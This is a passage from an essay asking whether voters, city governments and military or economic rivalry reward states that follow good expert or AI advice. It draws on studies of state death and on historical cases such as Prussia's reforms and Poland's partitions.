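Timing may explain much of the disagreement. Schraff's evidence comes from the first weeks of the emergency, when people often rally behind whoever is in charge, while Americans voted eight months later. Researchers also disagree about what caused the early rise in support. In *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support*, Damien Bol and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in Western Europe and attributed the rise to the lockdowns. If they are right, voters rewarded governments for a policy many experts had recommended. Schraff thought fear of the virus was the more likely cause.

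None of this evidence directly tests whether voters punish leaders for ignoring experts. All American counties had the same president in 2020, so comparing them shows how voters reacted to local infections, many of which he could not have prevented. In a county with a large meat-processing plant, for example, voters may have punished him partly for infections that spread at the plant.

Governors are a better comparison, because they chose different policies. Florida's Ron DeSantis lifted restrictions early, against the advice of many public health experts, while Michigan's Gretchen Whitmer kept strict ones for longer. Both won re-election comfortably in 2022. Of the governors who stood for re-election that November, only Nevada's lost. By then inflation and abortion had replaced the virus as the main issues, so voters may never have judged governors on how they handled it.

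Federal aid may also have protected incumbents. Research published by the Cato Institute reports that incumbents and their parties won 90% of elections for governor and the US Senate during the pandemic, up from 81% in the years before. It attributes the increase to the aid, for which state politicians could claim credit. As with disaster relief, the aid may have helped leaders whether or not they had followed expert advice.

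When incumbents win this often, elections change the mix of leaders slowly. If leaders who follow good advice lost 12% of their elections and those who ignore it lost 18%, that would be a large difference in politics. If half of all new leaders ignored the advice, the formula for entry and exit implies that 40% of leaders would ignore it in the long run, compared with 50% if voters didn't care whether leaders followed it. If term limits also forced half of all leaders to retire at each election, the share would be 49%, because retirement removes both kinds of leader at the same rate.

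### Cities that ignored their own experiments

Most government decisions are too small to decide an election. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to their communications with residents, such as clearer letters. The cities had run the trials themselves with help from outside specialists, so they could hardly dismiss the evidence as coming from a different kind of place. They adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases.

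The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether a city adopted the change. The best predictor was whether the city already sent that kind of message before the trial. The adoption rate was 67% for existing messages, because staff only had to change the wording of a letter that was going out anyway, and 12% for messages introduced by the trial. Cost doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the pattern was the same for emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

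City governments face hardly any selection pressure to follow better advice. A resident who receives a confusing letter about an unpaid bill doesn't know that the city tested a better one, and she is unlikely to vote against the mayor over it. Nor does the city lose business to a rival. Some cities still adopted the better version where it fitted most easily into existing work. If the same holds for AI, a city will follow a system's advice when someone has built it into the software that issues permits or schedules repairs, and will mostly ignore advice that arrives as a separate report.

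### What voters can see of AI advice

Several elected politicians have said they consult AI systems, or have had to disclose it. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published records of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT use, obtained under freedom of information law. Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, California, had used ChatGPT to draft talking points. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used AI tools for a second opinion.

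None of these politicians clearly defers to an AI system. A leader can ask for a second opinion and then ignore it, and a draft speech isn't a decision. To judge whether a leader defers, voters would have to know what the system recommended, what the leader would otherwise have done, and what the leader did. The records of Kyle's questions are unusual because they include even part of what the system recommended.

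Albania has gone further, at least in appearance. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" who would make public contracts free of corruption. Voters can easily see that announcement, but not whether officials accept the system's choices or whether it chooses better suppliers than officials did. Rama could gain votes for appearing to defer to the system even if the contracts don't improve, as fund managers might attract clients by advertising AI.

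Politicians can also follow AI advice without anyone noticing. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He had told nobody because he expected his colleagues to reject it if they knew. The councillors who voted on the text didn't notice, so residents were unlikely to.

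Kristersson's critics objected to his consulting a chatbot at all and did not point to any decision that had gone wrong because of it. If many voters feel the same way, they would judge leaders on how they reach decisions as well as on how those decisions turn out. A leader might then lose votes by openly following excellent AI advice, which would encourage other leaders to follow such advice in secret or not at all.

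Some of the best evidence on how ordinary people judge such choices concerns doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults act as jurors and judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the system recommended the standard treatment, jurors judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended the unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard treatment gained no similar advantage.

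If voters judged politicians this way, overriding an AI system would be most dangerous for a leader when the system's advice matched conventional wisdom and the leader's own idea then failed. But jurors hear about a single decision in detail and decide whether it was reasonable, while voters judge several years of decisions at once, and party loyalty often shapes their judgment. Many would presumably forgive their own side for ignoring a machine.

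Researchers could test this with hypothetical governors, as in the survey on disaster prevention. They would separately vary whether the AI recommended a policy, whether the governor followed the recommendation, and whether the policy worked. They should also not tell some respondents what the AI recommended. Most voters in real elections won't know what the AI advised, so an experiment that told every respondent would probably exaggerate the effect on those elections.

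## States under military and economic rivalry

When voters remove a government, the state keeps its borders and most of its officials, but a foreign army can end the state itself. People often have this danger in mind when they predict that governments will rely on AI because their rivals will, though conquest has ended very few states since 1945.

### Copy the winners or fall by the wayside

Kenneth Waltz applied the economists' reasoning to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so each has to protect itself. Waltz argued that if some do this well, the others will copy them or fail. He expected this combination of imitation and selection to make states more alike, especially in how they organise for war.

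Critics such as Alexander Wendt objected that selection can't explain much if hardly any states disappear. Waltz had already conceded that few states die while many firms do. He said he would bet on the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and even Uganda to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM. (The Soviet Union broke up twelve years later, and both companies are still trading.)

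A defender of Waltz can appeal to imitation, because seeing one state conquered may frighten a dozen governments into reform. But those governments still have to work out why that state lost. An army can lose because of bad generals, outdated recruitment or an ally that never turned up, so a government that copies the winner may copy the wrong thing.

Selection more plausibly explains why the territorial state became the normal way to organise a country. In medieval Europe it had competitors, such as leagues of trading cities. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, argued that territorial states had an advantage because they could standardise things like weights and measures, which helped their economies and so their ability to wage war. That contest took centuries, and the competing kinds of organisation were much less alike than two modern states that differ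 only in whether ministers follow their advisers.

### How often states disappear

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) was the first systematic study of how often states die and why. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. According to student notes on the article (Knowt, *State Death in the International System*), 50 of the 202 states that existed between 1816 and 2003 died, most of them by force. The 50 may be only the violent deaths, in which case the total was higher. Fazal notes in her later book, *State Death*, that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. These figures can both be right, because many of the 202 states were founded long after 1816.

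Violent deaths of states almost stopped after 1945. If nearly all of the 50 came before then, a state died violently about every two and a half years. If 60 states existed at any one time, the exit rate was about 0.65% a year, roughly a twelfth of the 8% rate for American factories.

Selection through state deaths alone would have been slow even in that violent period. Suppose half of all states in 1816 ignored good advice and died at twice the rate of the other half. If no new states were founded and none of those ignoring the advice began to follow it, they would still have made up about 36% of states in 1945. Counting states understates the change, because a conqueror also gains the land and people of the state it defeats.

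Fazal's main finding is that *buffer states*, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer first, so one of them may invade even if both would have preferred to leave it alone. She found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival.

*Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) found strong support for Fazal's explanation and none for an alternative, that territorial disputes both make a state a buffer and lead to its death. Buffer states were also more likely to lose their wars, which accounts for part of the danger they face.

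These results suggest that location, which a government can't change, can matter more than the quality of its decisions. They don't prove it, because a state's power is a poor measure of how well it makes decisions. A small, weak state may have excellent advisers, and a buffer state probably needs good diplomats more than any other state does. Nobody has measured how well the states in these studies were advised.

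### Prussia copies the army that beat it

Prussia is a good example of a state imitating a rival under threat, partly because its rulers were advised to change their army before they needed to. From 1793 revolutionary France raised enormous armies by conscription and promoted officers on ability. Prussia still relied on long-serving peasants and hired foreigners, led by officers who were nearly all noblemen. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, an officer who had studied the French victories, urged the Prussians to change and in 1806 proposed a national militia. The king and most of his generals preferred to keep the existing army.

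That October, Napoleon destroyed this army in two battles on a single day, at Jena and Auerstedt. He was in Berlin two weeks later. Under the peace treaty of 1807, Prussia lost about half its land and people.

The king then put Scharnhorst in charge of reform. In 1808 Prussia opened officer posts to commoners who passed an examination. Napoleon had limited the army to 42,000 men, so the reformers trained recruits briefly and sent them home as a reserve. Many nobles opposed conscription without the old exemptions, and the reformers did not get it until 1813. Prussia then fielded about 280,000 men, some 6% of its population, and helped drive Napoleon out of Germany.

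This example seems to fit Waltz's argument, but it has two problems. First, most of Napoleon's other opponents won without copying him. Russia still relied on serfs who served for 25 years, Austria largely kept its old army, and Britain used volunteers and paid its allies. Napoleon had also lost most of an army in Russia in 1812. The reforms surely helped Prussia, but it might have been on the winning side without them.

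The other problem is that Prussia survived long enough to reform only because a rival power found it useful. It had ignored good advice and been defeated, and Napoleon could have abolished it in 1807. Instead, he gave back half of it as a favour to the Russian tsar, who wanted a state between himself and France.

Prussia later became the model for other states. After it defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, France brought in general conscription and Japan based its general staff on the Prussian one. Britain, protected by the sea, did not conscript soldiers until 1916.

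### Poland-Lithuania reforms too late

Poland-Lithuania, one of the largest states in Europe, is the usual example of a country that refused to reform and disappeared. Any member of its parliament could block a law, which also ended the session and canceled everything passed in it. Between 1736 and 1763 no parliament completed its business. The army was limited to 24,000 men and often had fewer, while Prussia, with perhaps a quarter as many people, had about 80,000 in 1740. Stanisław Konarski, a priest and educator, argued for majority voting in a book that began to appear in 1760.

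In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took nearly a third of Poland. Parliament voted for an army of 100,000 in 1788, and in 1791 a new constitution abolished the veto. Russia invaded the following year. Prussia had signed an alliance with Poland in 1790 but refused to help, and then joined Russia in taking more land. By the end of 1795 the three neighbours had divided what was left.

Polish reformers tried to follow the advice in the 1760s by limiting the veto, but Russia and Prussia threatened them until they gave up, and Russia then made itself the guarantor of the old constitution. A weak Poland suited both neighbours. The reform of 1791 probably hastened the end of the Polish state, because it could have made Poland able to defend itself. In this case, the states doing the selecting punished Poland for following better advice. Firms rarely face this danger, because their rivals can't usually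 use force to stop them improving.

Location is the other rival explanation. Poland lay between three great powers with few natural barriers, and Fazal begins her history with it. Sweden's parliament was also powerful and open to foreign bribes, and Russia and Prussia had agreed to keep it that way. In August 1772, the same month the three powers signed the first partition of Poland, King Gustav III ended this system in a coup. Russia was busy fighting the Ottomans, the Baltic lay between its army and Stockholm, and Sweden survived. Gustav needed only a few loyal regiments to change the system, while Polish reformers had to get their changes through a parliament where one bribed member could block them.

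Sweden reformed faster than Poland, but it was also easier to defend, and two countries aren't enough to separate these causes. Earlier reform would probably have improved Poland's chances, but it is much less clear that Polish leaders could have carried it out.

### Why rivalry sometimes changes little

*Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, examines how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states. Dafoe has called the general idea "military–economic adaptationism". On this view, a society can choose which institutions to keep and which technologies to reject, but military and economic competition limits which of these choices last. The important question is when competition is strong enough to have this effect.

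*Technological Change and the International System* examined two hundred years of technology adoption and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. With several strong rivals, a government that falls behind has more reason to fear attack or coercion. If one state dominates, its leaders risk less by moving slowly. The countries studied survived and changed their policies, so this effect works through imitation.

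*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* found that competition produced larger, more centralised states where states were packed closely together, and larger but looser empires in sparse regions. Competition sped up centralisation only where rulers already had reasons to govern directly. The study also questions the view, held by many historians, that wars make rulers collect more from their subjects, because rulers try to collect as much as they can anyway.

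Strong allies can even reverse how a state responds to military pressure. According to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), democracies with strong allies after 1945 responded in the short term by cutting taxes and shifting money to social spending, and raised taxes only in the long run. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes at once but failed to build a lasting tax system. A threat that would have forced Prussia to reform may therefore have little immediate effect on a country that expects its allies to defend it.

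### Citing the rival

Governments already use rivalry as an argument about AI. In 2025 the US Congress considered a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual US states. Supporters warned that without the ban America would lose an AI arms race to China, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, so the argument doesn't always succeed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the theory behind such warnings, which is close to Waltz's. States try to preserve their relative power because they can't count on anyone's help, and AI could change that power by automating labour and strengthening armies. This gives states a reason to have good AI systems, but not to defer to them. A country could lead the world in AI and export it widely while its own officials routinely override the advice it gives. Perry World House's *Bureaucracy and the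 Future of Global AI Competition* describes something like this in the United States, which promotes its AI models abroad but has no clear vision of how its own bureaucracy should use them.

Rulers may also defer to AI for reasons unrelated to rivals. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an AI system, if its owner can control it, doesn't take bribes or build its own power base as a human official might. A dictator who fears a coup might prefer such a system to his generals even if it fought wars less well. That choice would increase deference to AI while making the state easier to defeat.

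### Which decisions could lose a country

Overriding good advice could do the most damage in the shortest time during a crisis. In June 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings, including some from his own spies, that Germany was about to invade. Within six months the Germans had captured millions of Soviet soldiers and reached the outskirts of Moscow. A smaller country would have been conquered, but the Soviet Union had room to retreat, factories it could move east, and allies. A state that overrode a correct AI warning of a missile or cyber attack today might have hours rather than months to recover.

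But in a crisis deference can be just as dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If a real attack came once in fifty years on average and a warning system gave one false alarm every thousand days, there would be about 18 false alarms for each real attack. A state that retaliated every time would probably start a war by mistake. A better adviser would account for the false alarms and report a 5% chance of attack after each alarm, but somebody would still have to decide how to respond.

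The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the military's long history of faith in digital models of the world, and gives examples of failures in which the systems were responding to faulty data. It also describes the military's pursuit of speed and efficiency as an imitation of private firms under fierce competition. If so, armies are copying habits that succeeded in different conditions. A bank learns within weeks which payments were fraudulent and can correct its software, but a general staff may go decades without a major war to test its systems, and its enemy is trying to deceive it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) similarly warns that AI has succeeded mostly in commerce, which is very different from war.

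In defence planning, a mistake can come many years before the loss it causes. A government that rejects good advice about which weapons to buy will see no difference until it has to fight. If a serious war has a 2% chance of starting each year, there is a 45% chance that forty years will pass without one. By then the ministers who made the choice will have retired, and the weapons will be obsolete. Exercises and other countries' wars provide some earlier feedback, but governments can dismiss both as unlike their own situation, as Prussia's generals did before Jena.

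A country that overrode good advice on industrial policy would normally just grow more slowly. If following AI advice added half a percentage point to annual growth, a rival that started level would have an economy about 28% larger after fifty years. That could pay for a much bigger army, but only after two generations. The benefit might also arrive late. *Engines of Power*, by Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe, compares AI to electricity and argues that such general-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly but with a delay, largely by making the whole economy more productive. A country could then override AI advice for several years, see how its neighbours did, and switch without losing much.

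### What protects badly advised states

North Korea shows how far a state can fall behind and still survive. Its income per person was similar to South Korea's in the early 1970s and is now roughly a thirtieth of it, by the Bank of Korea's estimates. Hardly any firm could survive such a gap. North Korea has nuclear weapons and a treaty with China, which would rather keep it as a buffer between itself and an American ally.

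Other states rely on the rule that countries shouldn't conquer each other. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States restored Kuwait's independence within seven months, regardless of how well the country had been governed. Fazal attributes the fall in violent state death since 1945 largely to American support for this rule, and she warns that it depends on American power and preferences. The rule did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022.

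None of these protections covers every threat. Nuclear weapons and size made the Soviet Union almost impossible to conquer, but they couldn't stop it from breaking apart in 1991 after years of economic failure. A badly advised state may also keep its independence but lose land, allies or international influence, which is a much more common penalty than ceasing to exist.

Even rare wars could select for well-advised states, but the effect depends on how often those wars end a state's independence. Suppose that a serious war has a 2% chance of starting each year, and that it ends a badly advised state's independence 30% of the time and a well-advised state's 10% of the time. Over a century, 55% of the badly advised states would survive, compared with 82% of the well-advised ones. If the two groups started out equal in number, the badly advised would make up 40% of the survivors. But if allies,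 nuclear weapons and the rule against conquest cut the chances of losing independence in a war to 3% and 1%, then 94% and 98% would survive, and the badly advised would make up 49% of the survivors.

The reply is stronger if it includes what victors do to the states they defeat. After 1945, American officials drafted a new constitution for Japan, so defeat changed how the country made decisions even though it survived as a state. A victor that relied on AI could similarly require a defeated state to use the same systems, perhaps to monitor it.

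But if wars are rare, the adviser is rarely tested in one. A flaw in an AI system that appears only when an enemy is trying to mislead it could go unnoticed through decades of peace. Meanwhile, governments that deferred to the system could do slightly better than their neighbours and persuade them to buy it. When war came, allies using the same system would all discover the flaw at once, and the state best placed to survive might be one that had kept ignoring the advice.
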